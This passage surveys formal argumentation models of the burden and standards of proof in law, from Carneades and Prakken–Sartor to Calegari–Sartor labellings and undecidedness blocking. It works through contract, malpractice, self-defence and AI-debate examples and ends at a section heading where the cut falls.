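Gordon and Walton leave the thresholds to the rules of each proceeding. For illustration, let α = 0.7, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. Suppose the plaintiff's letter has a weight of 0.8, a witness who supports him 0.4, and the defendant's evidence that she never accepted 0.3. For the statement "she accepted", P is 0.8 and C is 0.3. For "she did not accept", P is 0.3 and C is 0.8.

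| Standard | "She accepted" (0.8 against 0.3) | "She did not accept" (0.3 against 0.8) | Exact tie (0.5 against 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | met | met | both statements meet it |
| Preponderance of the evidence | met | not met | neither meets it |
| Clear and convincing evidence | met, with a lead of 0.5 | not met | neither meets it |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | not met, because 0.3 is above γ | not met | neither meets it |

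The plaintiff would win a civil case with this evidence, but a prosecutor who had to prove the same fact would lose. Under the criminal standard, neither statement counts as proven, even though the evidence for one is much stronger.

The witness with a weight of 0.4 does not affect any result, because only the strongest argument on each side counts. Gordon and Walton do not add up weights because arguments are rarely independent. Two witnesses who agree usually strengthen a case, but they may weaken it if they belong to a group whose members tend to support one another's false statements. The audience therefore has to combine the two testimonies into one argument and judge its weight. For similar reasons, Gordon and Walton do not treat the weights as probabilities, which would require statistics that courts seldom have. The model thus defines the form of each standard, but not how much doubt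 is reasonable.

Under these definitions, the three burdens are the same test applied with different proof standards and at different times. The burden of production uses the scintilla standard during the argument, and the burden of persuasion uses the full standard at the close. The tactical burden uses the full standard at the current moment, but the parties have to guess the result because judges and juries do not reveal their weights as they go along. One objection is that the scintilla standard would let a worthless argument meet the burden of production. Gordon and Walton answer that the other side can attack such an argument, so a party may meet the burden at one moment and fail it later. In Prakken and Sartor's account, by contrast, a burden of production plays no further part once it is met.

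### A game in which the players swap roles

In the grounded game described earlier, the proponent must remove every doubt and the opponent only has to raise one. These fixed roles suit the dispute about acceptance, where the plaintiff bears the burden of proof, but not the dispute about insanity, where the defendant bears it. The defendant would still be the opponent there, so she would win even if the evidence of insanity were evenly balanced.

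Prakken dealt with this in 2001 by designing a game between a plaintiff and a defendant who can each take either role, and Prakken and Sartor, in *Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion*, extended it in 2007. In the 2001 game, each party has a list of statements that it must prove. A player who argues for a statement on their own list acts as proponent and must *strictly defeat* the previous argument, which means defeating it without being open to defeat by it in return. A player acting as opponent may use an argument that merely matches the previous one. If the evidence of insanity is evenly balanced, the game goes as follows:

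1. The plaintiff, as proponent, argues that there is a contract because the defendant accepted his offer.
2. The defendant argues that she was insane and cites a medical statement. Insanity is on her list, so she acts as proponent. Her argument strictly defeats his because it supports an exception to the rule he relied on.
3. The plaintiff, now as opponent, cites a psychiatrist's report that she was sane. The two medical arguments defeat each other, which is enough for an opponent.
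4. The defendant needs an argument that strictly defeats the report. She has none, and a proponent may not repeat an argument, so the plaintiff wins.

The 2007 version also allows the players to argue about what belongs on the lists. If one player only raises doubt about a point, the other can argue that the first player bears the burden of persuasion on it and so has to do more. The players can also object to that argument and dispute who bears the burden for those objections. The plaintiff bears the burden for the main claim unless he can justify a different allocation.

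The grounded labelling gives an independent description of what the fixed-role game computes, but by 2011 nobody had found a semantics of Dung's kind that does this for the role-swapping game. The example suggests why this is difficult. An attack in an argumentation framework has the same force whoever makes it, whereas in the game a counterargument of equal strength is enough for the plaintiff in step 3 but would not be enough for the defendant in step 4.

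### Building the burden into defeat

By then Bas van Gijzel had translated Carneades into Dung's frameworks, so adopting Carneades would have solved the problem. Prakken and Sartor rejected that solution in *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation* because Carneades treats burdens and standards as independent settings. They argued that in law, a court first determines whether a statement or its negation needs proof, then applies a standard only to that one. In some cases a Carneades user must also rewrite the model during the trial, turning an exception into an ordinary premise once the party raising it has brought some evidence.

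Their own solution starts with two kinds of burden. A *default burden* lies on the main claim and normally on whatever a party offers in support of it. If the party fails to meet it, the claim is merely unproven. An *inverted burden* lies on a point the other side raises in reply, such as insanity in the contract case. If that side fails to meet it, the court treats the opposite as established.

Prakken and Sartor then let the burden determine which attacks succeed. Suppose that arguments A and B have contradictory conclusions and weights w(A) and w(B), and that β is the lead that the standard of proof requires. For the balance of probabilities, β is 0. Whether A defeats B depends on the burden attached to A's conclusion:

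- With an inverted burden, A defeats B only if w(A) > w(B) + β.
- With a default burden, A defeats B if w(A) ≥ w(B).
- With no burden, A defeats B if w(A) + β ≥ w(B).

Suppose the evidence on acceptance is tied at 0.5 for each side. The plaintiff's argument has a default burden, and the denial has no burden. Each is at least as strong as the other, so they defeat each other, and the grounded labelling leaves both undecided. The plaintiff has not proved acceptance, so he loses the case, although the court need not conclude that the defendant refused his offer.

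Now suppose that acceptance is clear and the tie concerns insanity. The argument for insanity has an inverted burden, so it would have to be stronger than the psychiatrist's report to defeat it. It isn't, so the report defeats the argument for insanity without being defeated in return. The report is therefore *in*, the argument for insanity is *out*, and the contract stands.

A higher standard of proof widens the range in which two arguments defeat each other. Prakken and Sartor use a β of 0.8 to illustrate proof beyond reasonable doubt. A prosecution argument with a weight of 0.95 then defeats a defence argument with a weight of 0.05 and is not defeated by it, but arguments with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 defeat each other. They use these numbers only as shorthand for judgments such as "much stronger", and courts do not have to calculate anything.

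Because the result is an ordinary argumentation framework, any of Dung's semantics can evaluate it. But Prakken and Sartor described only informally how a burden spreads to supporting statements, and left a formal rule to later work. If the defendant says that she was insane because she was hallucinating that week, the claim about hallucinations should presumably carry an inverted burden too. They also had not checked whether the new definition of defeat keeps the accepted conclusions consistent.

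### Why one side and not the other?

The most common starting point is that whoever asks a court for something should prove the facts that justify it. The US Supreme Court relied on this rule in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a case that Prakken and Sartor analyse in their 2007 paper. The parents of a disabled boy said their school district's education plan for him was inappropriate and wanted the district to pay for private schooling. The statute did not specify who had the burden of proof, and the Court placed it on the parents because they were seeking relief.

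The parents argued that a party should have to prove facts it is in a special position to know, and that the school knew more about its plan. Gordon and colleagues likewise note that civil procedure may place the burden on the party with better access to the evidence. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in this case because the statute already gave parents ways to obtain the information. The parents also argued that putting the burden on schools would encourage them to prepare better plans. The Court accepted that it might, but said it would also raise administrative and litigation costs, which Congress had repeatedly tried to reduce.

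Another reason to put the burden on one side is that the other side would have to prove a negative. In Carneades, anyone who attacks an expert's reliability must bring evidence, because it is easier to find one instance of unreliable behaviour than to show that there has never been any. Linna and Linna report that courts can take this difficulty into account, and can also make exceptions for weaker parties such as consumers. A negative is hard to prove when someone must rule out a great many possibilities. The wording of a claim is a poor guide to this difficulty, since "she was sane" and "she was not insane" describe the same fact.

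Courts also consider which mistake would be worse. The presumption of innocence protects an accused person from conviction when the facts remain in doubt, even though this means courts sometimes acquit the guilty.

These reasons can conflict, as an Italian case in the same paper by Prakken and Sartor shows. Under a 1909 statute, archaeological objects found in Italy belong to the State, but people could own objects from earlier finds and leave them to their heirs. The authorities found Mr. L. with such objects and prosecuted him for archaeological theft. He said that they were found before 1909 and that he had inherited them. The criminal judge required the prosecution to prove State ownership and acquitted him because "absolute uncertainty remained" about when the objects were found. The State then sued him for them. The civil courts, up to the Court of Cassation, required him to prove the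 earlier date, and he lost the objects.

No single reason explains both results. Mr. L. had the same access to evidence about his family's past in both trials. The State made the demand in both, so the rule from *Schaffer* would have placed the burden on the State each time. The harm of a wrongful conviction explains the criminal judgment, but not why the civil courts departed from the ordinary rule when no conviction was at stake. They relied partly on a different reason, that archaeological objects usually belong to the State. Even the Court of Cassation's criminal decisions had conflicted over who should prove ownership.

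Prakken and Sartor conclude that the principles for allocating burdens can be "vague, open-textured and conflicting", like those in any other area of law. Their formal model can represent a dispute between such principles, but someone must still supply the priorities that settle it. Courts can also depart from the general rules in special cases on grounds of fairness.

R. H. Gaskins took a harsher view, which Walton and Macagno discuss. He called the burden of proof "the law's response to ignorance" and thought that skilful advocates use it to turn an opponent's lack of proof into an argument for their own side. The evidence scholar R. J. Allen replied that litigation always involves deciding under uncertainty, so arguments from ignorance are legitimate there, and that the parties know the standards of proof in advance. His reply defends the standards better than it defends the way courts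 allocate burdens, since courts can disagree about the allocation. In *Schaffer*, a district court placed the burden on the school district, and an appeal court then placed it on the parents.

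## How can a burden of persuasion turn an undecided label into a verdict?

Once a court has settled who bears the burden of persuasion, a formal model should be able to determine who wins. If the evidence on whether the defendant accepted the offer is tied, Prakken and Sartor's model labels both arguments undecided, and the reader has to infer that the plaintiff loses. Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, include that inference in the labelling. If doubt remains about an argument whose conclusion carries a burden, that argument is labelled *out* and can no longer defeat any others.

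Their method labels the arguments twice. The first pass is the ordinary grounded labelling, which ignores burdens. The second pass revises only the undecided arguments, so a burden cannot change the label of an argument that the evidence has already established (*in*) or defeated (*out*).

### The rules of the second pass

An argument in this model can contain shorter arguments, called *subarguments*. For example, "She followed the guidelines, so she was diligent, so she is not liable" contains "She followed the guidelines" and "She followed the guidelines, so she was diligent." One argument attacks another by contradicting its conclusion or the conclusion of any of its subarguments. Some rules have priority over others, and an attack fails if the step under attack has priority over the attacker.

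Let φ be the conclusion of an argument A, ¬φ the opposite claim, and Φ the set of claims that carry a burden. Φ may not contain both a claim and its opposite. A *rival* of A is an argument B for ¬φ. A's *direct subarguments*, written A′, are the ones that supply the premises of its last step. B ≻ A means that B has priority over A, and A ⊁ B means that A has no priority over B. The second pass applies these tests to every argument that the first pass left undecided:

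| Result for A | Where the burden lies | Test on rivals | | Test on direct subarguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *in* | ¬φ ∈ Φ | no B with B ≻ A is *in* | and | no A′ is *out* |
| *in* | ¬φ ∉ Φ | every B with A ⊁ B is *out* | and | every A′ is *in* |
| *out* | φ ∈ Φ | some B with A ⊁ B is not *out* | or | some A′ is not *in* |
| *out* | φ ∉ Φ | some B with B ≻ A is *in* | or | some A′ is *out* |

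If no row applies, A stays undecided.

An argument must pass both tests to be accepted, and it is rejected if it fails either one. When the burden lies on the opposite claim, an argument is *in* unless a rival with priority is accepted or one of its premises is rejected. When the argument itself carries the burden, an undecided rival or an undecided premise is enough to make it fail. Suppose the prosecution relies on a witness to show that a killing was not self-defence, and the witness's reliability is in doubt. The prosecution has then failed to meet its burden, even if nobody has attacked its conclusion directly. The last column of the table gives the rule for how a burden spreads to the supporting steps, which Prakken and Sartor had left to later work.

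In their commentary, Calegari and Sartor describe the bottom row more loosely, saying that an argument is rejected if any rival is accepted, without mentioning priority. On this reading, the second pass could accept one of two evenly matched arguments and reject the other, even if no burden of persuasion justified the choice.

### A doctor who cannot prove her diligence

Their main example is a malpractice case. Doctors are liable for harm to a patient unless they were not negligent, and this exception has priority over the general rule. A doctor who followed the medical guidelines was not negligent, and one who broke them was. Everyone agrees that the patient suffered harm, but the evidence on whether the doctor followed the guidelines is evenly balanced.

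In the first pass, only the argument for harm is *in*. "She followed the guidelines" and "she broke the guidelines" attack each other, so both are undecided. This leaves the arguments for and against negligence undecided, then the argument that she is not liable, and finally the patient's argument that she is, so a court that stopped here would have no verdict.

Now place the burden on the claim that she was not negligent, as Italian law does. The second pass goes as follows:

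1. *The guidelines.* Neither claim carries a burden and neither argument has priority. Accepting one would require the other to be *out*, and neither can be *out* without an accepted rival that has priority over it. Both stay undecided.
2. *"She was negligent, because she broke the guidelines."* The burden lies on the opposite claim, so this argument gets the benefit of the doubt. It has no rival with priority, and its premise is undecided, which is good enough. It becomes *in*.
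3. *"She was not negligent, because she followed the guidelines."* This argument carries the burden and its premise is not *in*, so it becomes *out*.
4. *"She is not liable, because she was not negligent."* Its premise is *out*, so it becomes *out* too.
5. *"She is liable, because the patient suffered harm."* Its only rival is now *out* and its premise is *in*, so it becomes *in*.

Under this labelling, the doctor loses and counts as negligent, even though the only ground offered for negligence, that she broke the guidelines, remains undecided. Calegari and Sartor accept this result. In their view, a court can accept a conclusion because the other side failed to prove the opposite and still be unsure of its premises.

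The same evidence gives different verdicts when the burdens of persuasion change. Calegari and Sartor work out the second and third rows of the table below, and the other rows follow from their rules.

| Claims that carry a burden | Did she follow the guidelines? | Was she negligent? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| "not negligent" | undecided | yes | yes |
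| "liable" and "not negligent" | undecided | yes | yes |
| "liable" | undecided | undecided | no |
| "liable" and "negligent" | undecided | no | no |

The third row contains the inverted burden described earlier. The patient has to persuade the court that the doctor is liable, and the doctor has to persuade it that she was diligent. The doubt about the guidelines affects both claims, but the rules settle diligence first. The doctor's argument for her diligence is therefore already *out* when the patient's argument is assessed, and it can no longer cast doubt on liability. The patient then has to prove only the harm, which nobody disputes, so the patient wins. In the fourth row the doctor has no burden on diligence, so her undecided argument still stands and the patient loses.

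### What completing the labelling adds

After the second pass, the labels may violate the conditions for a complete labelling. For example, the argument that the doctor was negligent is *in* even though its attacker, the argument that she followed the guidelines, is only undecided. Calegari and Sartor therefore define a *completion*, which keeps every *in* and *out* from the second pass and changes undecided labels until both conditions hold again. If there are several completions, they choose the one with the fewest *in* labels and call it the *grounding*.

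In the malpractice case, the negligence argument is *in*, so all its attackers must be *out*, including "she followed the guidelines". That argument can be *out* only if one of its attackers is *in*, and its only attacker is "she broke the guidelines". The completed labelling must therefore accept that she broke them, even though nobody has brought new evidence on the point. Completion is based on the idea that anyone who accepts an argument must also accept its subarguments, even if the argument is *in* only because of a burden.

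Completion makes the labels coherent, but it turns a failure of proof into a finding of fact, which can be uncomfortable, as the self-defence example shows. A woman shot and killed a robber in her house, admittedly on purpose, but the evidence conflicts on whether he was threatening her with a gun or running away. The first pass accepts the killing and the intent, and leaves everything else undecided.

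The prosecution bears the burden on all three points: the killing, the intent and the absence of self-defence. In the second pass, the argument that she acted in self-defence gets the benefit of the doubt and becomes *in*, although the threat it rests on stays undecided. The argument that this was therefore not murder also becomes *in*. It has priority over the argument for murder, which becomes *out*, and the court acquits her. The doctor was found liable and the prosecution fails here because each had to remove a doubt about a fact and could not. In the completed labelling, the claim that the robber was threatening her with a gun is also accepted, although no one has established it.

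The two trials of Mr. L. over the archaeological objects suggest that courts do not reason this way. If the date is modelled as a premise of the argument about ownership, a completed labelling would accept an early date in the criminal trial and a late one in the civil trial. The labelling before completion gives the same two verdicts but leaves the date undecided in both trials, and the criminal judge also left it undecided.

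### An argument that defeats itself

Completion can also be impossible. Calegari and Sartor consider a chain of three arguments, in which the first simply asserts ¬c, the second infers p from ¬c, and the third infers c from p. If ¬c carries the burden of persuasion, one would expect the party who has to prove it to lose, since the claim leads to its own denial.

Calegari and Sartor label the arguments for ¬c and p *out* and the argument for c undecided. They report that no completion exists. In a complete labelling, an argument can be *out* only if one of its attackers is *in*. The only attacker of the argument for ¬c is the argument for c, which can never be *in* because it contains ¬c as a step and so attacks itself.

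The problem seems more basic than completion, because even their labelling does not fit the rules. The argument for c rests on the argument for p, which is *out*, so by the bottom row of the table the argument for c should also be *out*. The argument for ¬c then has no rival left, so it becomes *in*. The arguments for p and c then become *in* too, and the argument for c makes the argument for ¬c *out* again. Read literally, the rules go in a circle and give no labelling.

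### Doing it in one pass

A year later, *The Burden of Persuasion in Structured Argumentation* (Calegari, Riveret and Sartor, 2021) replaced the two passes with one and made two changes. First, an argument that carries a burden defeats a rival only if it has priority over that rival, while an argument without a burden defeats a rival unless the rival has priority over it. Second, an argument that carries a burden is *out* if any of its defeaters is *in* or undecided. The usual conditions apply to all other arguments. If several labellings satisfy these rules, the paper uses the one that leaves the most arguments undecided.

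The new version also states the law of malpractice differently. The doctor is liable if there was harm and nobody has shown that she was diligent, so her argument for diligence attacks the patient's argument directly, without a separate argument that she is not liable. The verdicts in both cases stay the same, but the findings behind them do not:

| Question | Two passes | Two passes, completed | One pass |
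|---|---|---|---|
| Did the doctor follow the guidelines? | undecided | no | undecided |
| Was she negligent? | yes | yes | undecided |
| Is she liable? | yes | yes | yes |
| Did the robber threaten the woman? | undecided | yes | undecided |
| Did she act in self-defence? | yes | yes | undecided |
| Did she commit murder? | no | no | no |

The one-pass version decides little beyond the case itself. It rejects the argument for murder without accepting the argument that there was no murder, which is arguably what an acquittal for lack of proof means. It also handles the self-defeating chain better. The argument for c attacks itself and stays undecided, which is enough to make the burdened argument for ¬c *out*. Oddly, the argument for p stays undecided even though its only premise is *out*, but the party with the burden loses, as it should.

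In both versions, a burdened argument wins a direct conflict if it has priority, however slight its advantage. A follow-up paper, *Burdens of persuasion and standards of proof in structured argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2021), adds standards of proof, which define how much stronger the burdened argument has to be.

### When the burden itself is open to argument

These examples fix the set Φ in advance. In real cases the parties may have to argue about it, or a burden may arise only once certain facts are established. A sister paper, *A Model for the Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020), already covered burdens that follow from arguments. *Burden of Persuasion* (Pisano, Calegari and colleagues, 2023) makes them part of a *meta-argumentation* model with two levels. The lower level holds the ordinary arguments about the case, and the upper level holds arguments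 about those arguments, such as "this argument carries a burden", "it has met its burden" and "it has not met its burden".

Their example comes from European anti-discrimination law. A woman says that her employer passed her over for promotion because of her sex. If she shows indications of discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. The argument that creates this burden is an ordinary argument on the lower level, and an opponent could attack it, though nobody does in the example. The arguments for and against discrimination attack each other, and the grounded labelling leaves both undecided.

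The upper level has three stable labellings: the employer's argument carries no burden, carries a burden and has met it, or carries a burden and has failed to meet it. Pisano and colleagues check each against the grounded labelling of the lower level. That labelling accepts the argument that creates the burden, which rules out the first, and leaves the employer's argument undecided, which rules out the second. Only the third remains, so the model removes the employer's argument and accepts that there was discrimination.

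In the malpractice case, where the burden is inverted, two of the upper level's nine stable labellings pass the check. In one, the doctor fails to prove her diligence and the patient proves the doctor's liability. In the other, both fail. Getting the usual legal answer requires an additional rule for choosing the labelling in which more of the burdened arguments succeed.

Searching through stable labellings also becomes slow as cases grow, so Pisano and colleagues built a faster procedure into their argumentation software, Arg2P. It computes the grounded labelling, finds the burdened arguments that do not depend on other burdened arguments still awaiting assessment, and adds an attack on each one that is not *in*. It then recomputes the labelling and moves on to the next burdened arguments. In the malpractice case, the procedure rejects the doctor's argument for diligence first, and the patient's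 argument for liability is *in* by the time the procedure reaches it. Pisano and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the procedure always agrees with their formal model. It also requires that the burdened arguments form no cycle, because a cycle would leave it no argument to start from.

### Choosing among reasonable positions

Kampik and colleagues focus mainly on cycles in their model and place burdens on individual arguments instead of claims. They use the burdens to choose among the positions that a semantics already allows, without relabeling anything. They call the set of arguments that one such position accepts an *extension*.

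The arguments come in levels. Level 0 holds the unburdened arguments, level 1 those with a light burden, level 2 those with a heavier one, and so on. The method has three steps:

1. Find all the extensions of the whole framework.
2. Find the extensions of the framework that contains only the level 0 arguments, and keep the extensions from step 1 that preserve as much of these as possible.
3. Add the level 1 arguments to the small framework, find its extensions, and filter again. Continue in this way through the levels.

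"As much as possible" means that the method drops a candidate extension E if another candidate E′ keeps everything E shares with each extension S of the smaller frameworks considered so far (E ∩ S ⊆ E′ ∩ S), and shares strictly more with at least one S.

Their doctor example has four arguments. The patient argues for liability (l) because the therapy failed and harmed him. The doctor's expert answers (a) that the doctor was diligent because the therapy nearly always works, as an article in a leading journal shows, and that one such journal is enough evidence. The patient's expert replies (b) that a more successful therapy was available. The court's expert objects (c) that b relies on too small a part of the literature. Argument a attacks l, and it also attacks c because it includes the claim that one journal is enough. Since c attacks b and b attacks a, the three experts' arguments form a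 cycle.

Only l is on level 0, and taken alone it has no attackers, so the small framework has the single extension {l}. Under grounded or preferred semantics the ring stays undecided, so the whole framework's only extension is the empty set, and the filter has no alternatives to choose between. Kampik and colleagues conclude that such semantics are usually too skeptical for this purpose. CF2 semantics, which lets a reasoner pick one argument from an odd ring, gives the three extensions {a}, {b, l} and {c, l}. The filter drops {a} because it doesn't contain l. Both of the others do, so the doctor is liable.

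The drawback of {c, l} is that the doctor's expert attacks both accepted arguments and neither attacks back, which no complete labelling would allow. A court justifying its judgment from this extension could not say what was wrong with the doctor's evidence, only that she had failed to put it beyond doubt. Kampik and colleagues also mention a more cautious family of semantics, based on *weak admissibility*. These semantics treat the ring as a contradiction, set all three experts aside and accept only l, which seems closer to how a judge would explain the decision.

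Their second example has five arguments, v, w, x, y and z, and two levels of burden. The arguments v, w and z all attack one another, and so do x and y. Each extension therefore contains one of v, w and z and one of x and y, which makes six extensions. No burden falls on v or w, a light one falls on x, and a heavy one falls on y and z.

Level 0 contains only v and w, so a reasoner can accept either. The filter removes the two extensions that contain z, leaving {v, x}, {v, y}, {w, x} and {w, y}. Adding x creates no new conflict, because its only attacker, y, has not been added yet. The filter then removes the extensions that contain y, so the final answer is either {v, x} or {w, x}.

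The burdens have settled two conflicts but not the third. The skeptical and credulous tests that Kampik and colleagues suggest for the remaining extensions do not help here, because v and w both pass although they attack each other. The model can break a tie only between arguments on different levels. If w moved up to level 1, the answer would be {v, x}. The model can therefore guarantee a winner only if two opposing main claims never share a level.

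The method also has no effect when the semantics gives only one extension, as grounded semantics always does, because there is nothing to choose between. Kampik and colleagues contrast their method with models that prefer some arguments outright, where the preferred argument may win even if the evidence is against it. A longer version, *A comprehensive account of the burden of persuasion in abstract argumentation* (Kampik, Gabbay and Sartor, 2023), shows that the filter generalises to a way of choosing extensions by preference.

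### Where the two approaches disagree

Kampik and colleagues raise two objections to the labelling of Calegari and colleagues. One concerns an argument that attacks both itself and a burdened argument. The burden labelling leaves the self-attacking argument undecided, which is enough to make the burdened argument *out*. Kampik and colleagues think an argument that defeats itself should not defeat anything else. They recommend SCF2, a refinement of CF2 that ignores self-attacking arguments, so the burdened argument survives.

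Ignoring a self-attacking argument is reasonable if it is a muddled remark by the other side. But the argument u, which stood for the judge's ignorance about an unrevealed coin, also attacks itself. If a debater has the burden of showing that the coin came up heads, the burden labelling makes this debater lose, since nobody has seen the coin. SCF2 ignores u, accepts "heads" and lets the debater win. A bare framework does not record whether a self-attack represents nonsense or missing information, so the modeller has to know which it is before choosing a method.

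The other objection is harder to answer. It uses the framework from the story about Alice, Bob, Carole and David, with one more argument for K to attack. Alice and Bob contradict each other, but each gives a reason to reject Carole's claim that David is unreliable. Suppose one party has to prove that David is trustworthy. In the burden labelling, the doubt about Alice and Bob makes Carole's claim doubtful too, and that is enough to defeat the argument for David. In the model of Kampik and colleagues, every extension accepts either Alice or Bob, so Carole's claim fails in all of them and the party with the burden wins. The disagreement is about whether an objection's failure should be treated as uncertain when only the reason for it is in doubt.

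## What does one undecided subclaim do to the claim above it?

In a complete labelling, an argument is undecided if at least one of its attackers is undecided and none is accepted. It can in turn make the arguments it attacks undecided, however long the chain. For example, suppose an unrevealed coin toss leaves the bottom argument in a chain of ten undecided, and each of the others is attacked only by the one below it. Then all ten are undecided.

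An accepted attacker stops undecided status from spreading further, because it makes its target *out* whatever the status of the other attackers. In the story about David, proof that Carole was lying would defeat her claim that he is unreliable. The argument for trusting him would then be *in*, even though nobody had settled the conflict between Alice and Bob. Undecided status also spreads through support. If a claim needs all its subclaims, one undecided subclaim keeps it from being accepted.

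### Letting doubt spread or stopping it

In *defeasible logic*, which uses rules that allow exceptions, a statement is *ambiguous* if one line of reasoning supports it, another supports its opposite, and no priority between the rules settles the conflict. *Ambiguity-propagating* versions of the logic let the doubt spread to further conclusions, while *ambiguity-blocking* versions confine it to the disputed statement.

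In *Annotated Defeasible Logic*, Governatori and Maher (2017) work through a criminal case both ways. One piece of evidence suggests that the defendant was responsible, and an equally reliable piece suggests the opposite. The rule that a responsible defendant is guilty has priority over the presumption that a defendant is not guilty.

In the blocking version, nobody has proved responsibility, so the rule about guilt does not apply. Nothing then opposes the presumption, so the defendant is not guilty. In the propagating version, responsibility has some support, which is enough for the rule about guilt to cancel the presumption. Neither "guilty" nor "not guilty" follows. The formal difference between the versions is small. *A flexible framework for defeasible logics* explains that the propagating version lets a stronger rule overrule a weaker one once the stronger rule's premises have support,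 even if they are not proved. It therefore draws fewer conclusions, which may be an advantage when a wrong conclusion is harmful.

Governatori and Maher then add a rule that gives compensation to anyone found not guilty, with no compensation as the default. The blocking version concludes that the defendant should be compensated, although nobody has refuted the evidence of responsibility. The propagating version reaches no conclusion about compensation. Governatori and Maher reject both results, and let each rule specify the standard that its premises must meet. The compensation rule now requires innocence to be proved under the propagating version, and the defendant has no such proof. Nothing then opposes the default, so the blocking version can conclude that no compensation is due.

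| Question | Doubt spreads everywhere | Doubt stops everywhere | A standard for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the defendant responsible? | unresolved | unresolved | unresolved |
| Is the defendant guilty? | unresolved | no | no, but innocence is not beyond reasonable doubt |
| Is compensation due? | unresolved | yes | no |

In *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Rotolo (2023) use the same case to argue that criminal law needs both kinds of reasoning within one legal system. One unresolved fact can also have different effects in different courts. In another example from Governatori and Maher, a strong person injures a weaker one and claims to have been under threat, but nobody can establish whether the threat was real. The difference in strength supports a credible argument that the injury was unjustified. This argument is enough for civil liability but not criminal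 liability, because the possible threat leaves it in doubt.

### The benefit of the doubt

In a complete labelling, an argument cannot be accepted while one of its attackers is undecided. Dondio and Longo (2018) wanted to allow this, motivated by the legal maxim *in dubio pro reo*, "when in doubt, in favour of the accused". In their example, Carol is on trial and the court presumes her innocent. Bob says he saw Carol stab the victim, Ann says she saw Carol shoot the victim, and nobody has found the body. The two testimonies attack each other, and both attack the presumption of innocence.

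The grounded labelling leaves all three arguments undecided. Both preferred labellings reject the presumption, because each accepts one of the witnesses. Dondio and Longo would leave the testimonies undecided and accept that Carol is innocent. They grant that the preferred labellings would give the right answer if the court knew one of the witnesses was telling the truth.

Dondio and Longo (2021), in *Weakly Complete Semantics Based on Undecidedness Blocking*, turn this idea into a general definition. A *weakly complete labelling* meets the conditions for a complete labelling, except that an argument with some undecided attackers and no accepted ones may be either undecided or *in*. The definition includes every complete labelling, as well as labellings in which undecidedness stops spreading at one or more arguments.

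One version of the semantics, the *undecidedness-blocking grounded labelling*, leaves an unresolved cycle of attacks undecided but ignores that cycle's attacks on arguments outside it. Attacks within the cycle must still count, because if two arguments that attack each other could both ignore undecided attackers, both would be accepted. Every framework has exactly one such labelling, and any argument that is not part of a cycle is labelled *in* or *out*.

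Dondio and Longo's semantics gives up *admissibility*, the requirement that a set of accepted arguments answer every attack on its members. It accepts Carol's innocence although no accepted argument attacks either testimony. They point out that, without admissibility, a rebuttal that merely contradicts an objection is enough to rescue the claim under attack. Their semantics still never accepts two arguments when one attacks the other.

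In the story about David, Alice's and Bob's arguments stay undecided under blocking, so their attacks on Carole's claim lapse. Her claim that David is unreliable is therefore *in*, and the argument for trusting him is *out*. The grounded labelling leaves the argument for trusting him undecided, and both preferred labellings accept it. Blocking would have predicted none of the students' responses on these two arguments in the scientific version of Cramer and Guillaume's 2018 experiment, so it describes their reasoning poorly. But the presumption of innocence is a policy about which errors to avoid, and it need not match how people judge conflicting articles about an enzyme.

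### Why a reasoner may need both

Billington (2026), in *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic*, argues that any logic for reasoning about what is likely needs both a blocking and a propagating method. The argument rests on a puzzle about whether to conclude a claim, e, that a known fact makes likely. Another claim, d, would make the opposite of e likely, but the evidence for and against d is evenly balanced.

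Someone looking for the best bet should accept e, because the evidence against it depends on d, which is doubtful, and is therefore weaker than the evidence for it. Someone who must be sure beyond reasonable doubt should not accept e, because d may be true. Billington considers each answer correct for its purpose, so a logic with only one method will sometimes be wrong. Blocking is appropriate when the benefit of being right outweighs the penalty for being wrong, and propagating is appropriate when the penalty is greater. Billington adds that a proof must make explicit which method was used.

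Billington matches proof beyond reasonable doubt with propagating, whereas Dondio and Longo match it with blocking. These positions are compatible because they put different claims at the top. Suppose e is the defendant's guilt and d is a disputed alibi. Propagating the doubt about the alibi prevents a conviction, while blocking it would allow one. In Carol's case, the top claim is innocence and the doubt concerns the accusations, so blocking protects her. Which party benefits from propagating or blocking therefore depends on whose claim is being tested and whose evidence is in doubt.

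### One debate tree under two rules

The same choice arises in a debate between AI systems. Suppose a claimant asserts R, the root of the tree, and an objector attacks it with O. The judge would accept R if there were no objection, but cannot tell whether O is true. Two default rules could produce a verdict:

- *Root rule*: the claimant must establish the root. Doubt spreads up the tree, and R loses unless it ends up *in*.
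- *Leaf rule*: whoever asserts a leaf must establish it. Every unsettled leaf is *out*, and the other labels follow from that.

Under the root rule, O is undecided, so R is undecided and the claimant loses. Under the leaf rule, O is *out* because the objector has not established it. R then has no remaining attacker, so it is *in* and the claimant wins.

Now suppose the claimant answers O with a rebuttal, P, and the judge cannot settle P. The judge examines only the leaves, so O's status depends on P's. Under the root rule, P is undecided, which makes O and then R undecided, and the claimant loses as before. Under the leaf rule, P is *out*, so O is *in* and R is *out*, and the claimant now loses under this rule too.

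If the objector attacks P with another unsettled assertion, Q, the rules again give different results. The leaf rule rejects Q, which makes P *in*, O *out* and R *in*.

| Last assertion, which the judge cannot settle | Who made it | Verdict on R under the root rule | Verdict on R under the leaf rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | objector | rejected | accepted |
| P | claimant | rejected | rejected |
| Q | objector | rejected | accepted |

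In a single chain like this one, whoever made the last unsettled assertion loses under the leaf rule, while the claimant always loses under the root rule.

The comparison extends to trees with many branches, as long as each statement attacks only the one above it. Accepting one of the claimant's leaves can never hurt R, and accepting one of the objector's can never help it. R is therefore *in* under the root rule only if it would still win with all the claimant's unsettled leaves rejected and all the objector's accepted. The leaf rule also rejects the claimant's unsettled leaves, but it rejects the objector's too. That cannot hurt R, so any claim that wins under the root rule also wins under the leaf rule.

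The result of undecidedness blocking depends on how the modeller represents the judge's ignorance, so it does not settle the choice between them. If the self-attacking argument u attacks O, that attack has no effect, so O is accepted and R is rejected. If O and its denial attack each other instead, O stays undecided and R is accepted. Dondio and Longo illustrate the same sensitivity with a chain of arguments in which stopping the undecidedness one step later changes which of two arguments wins.

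### Where the debate stops

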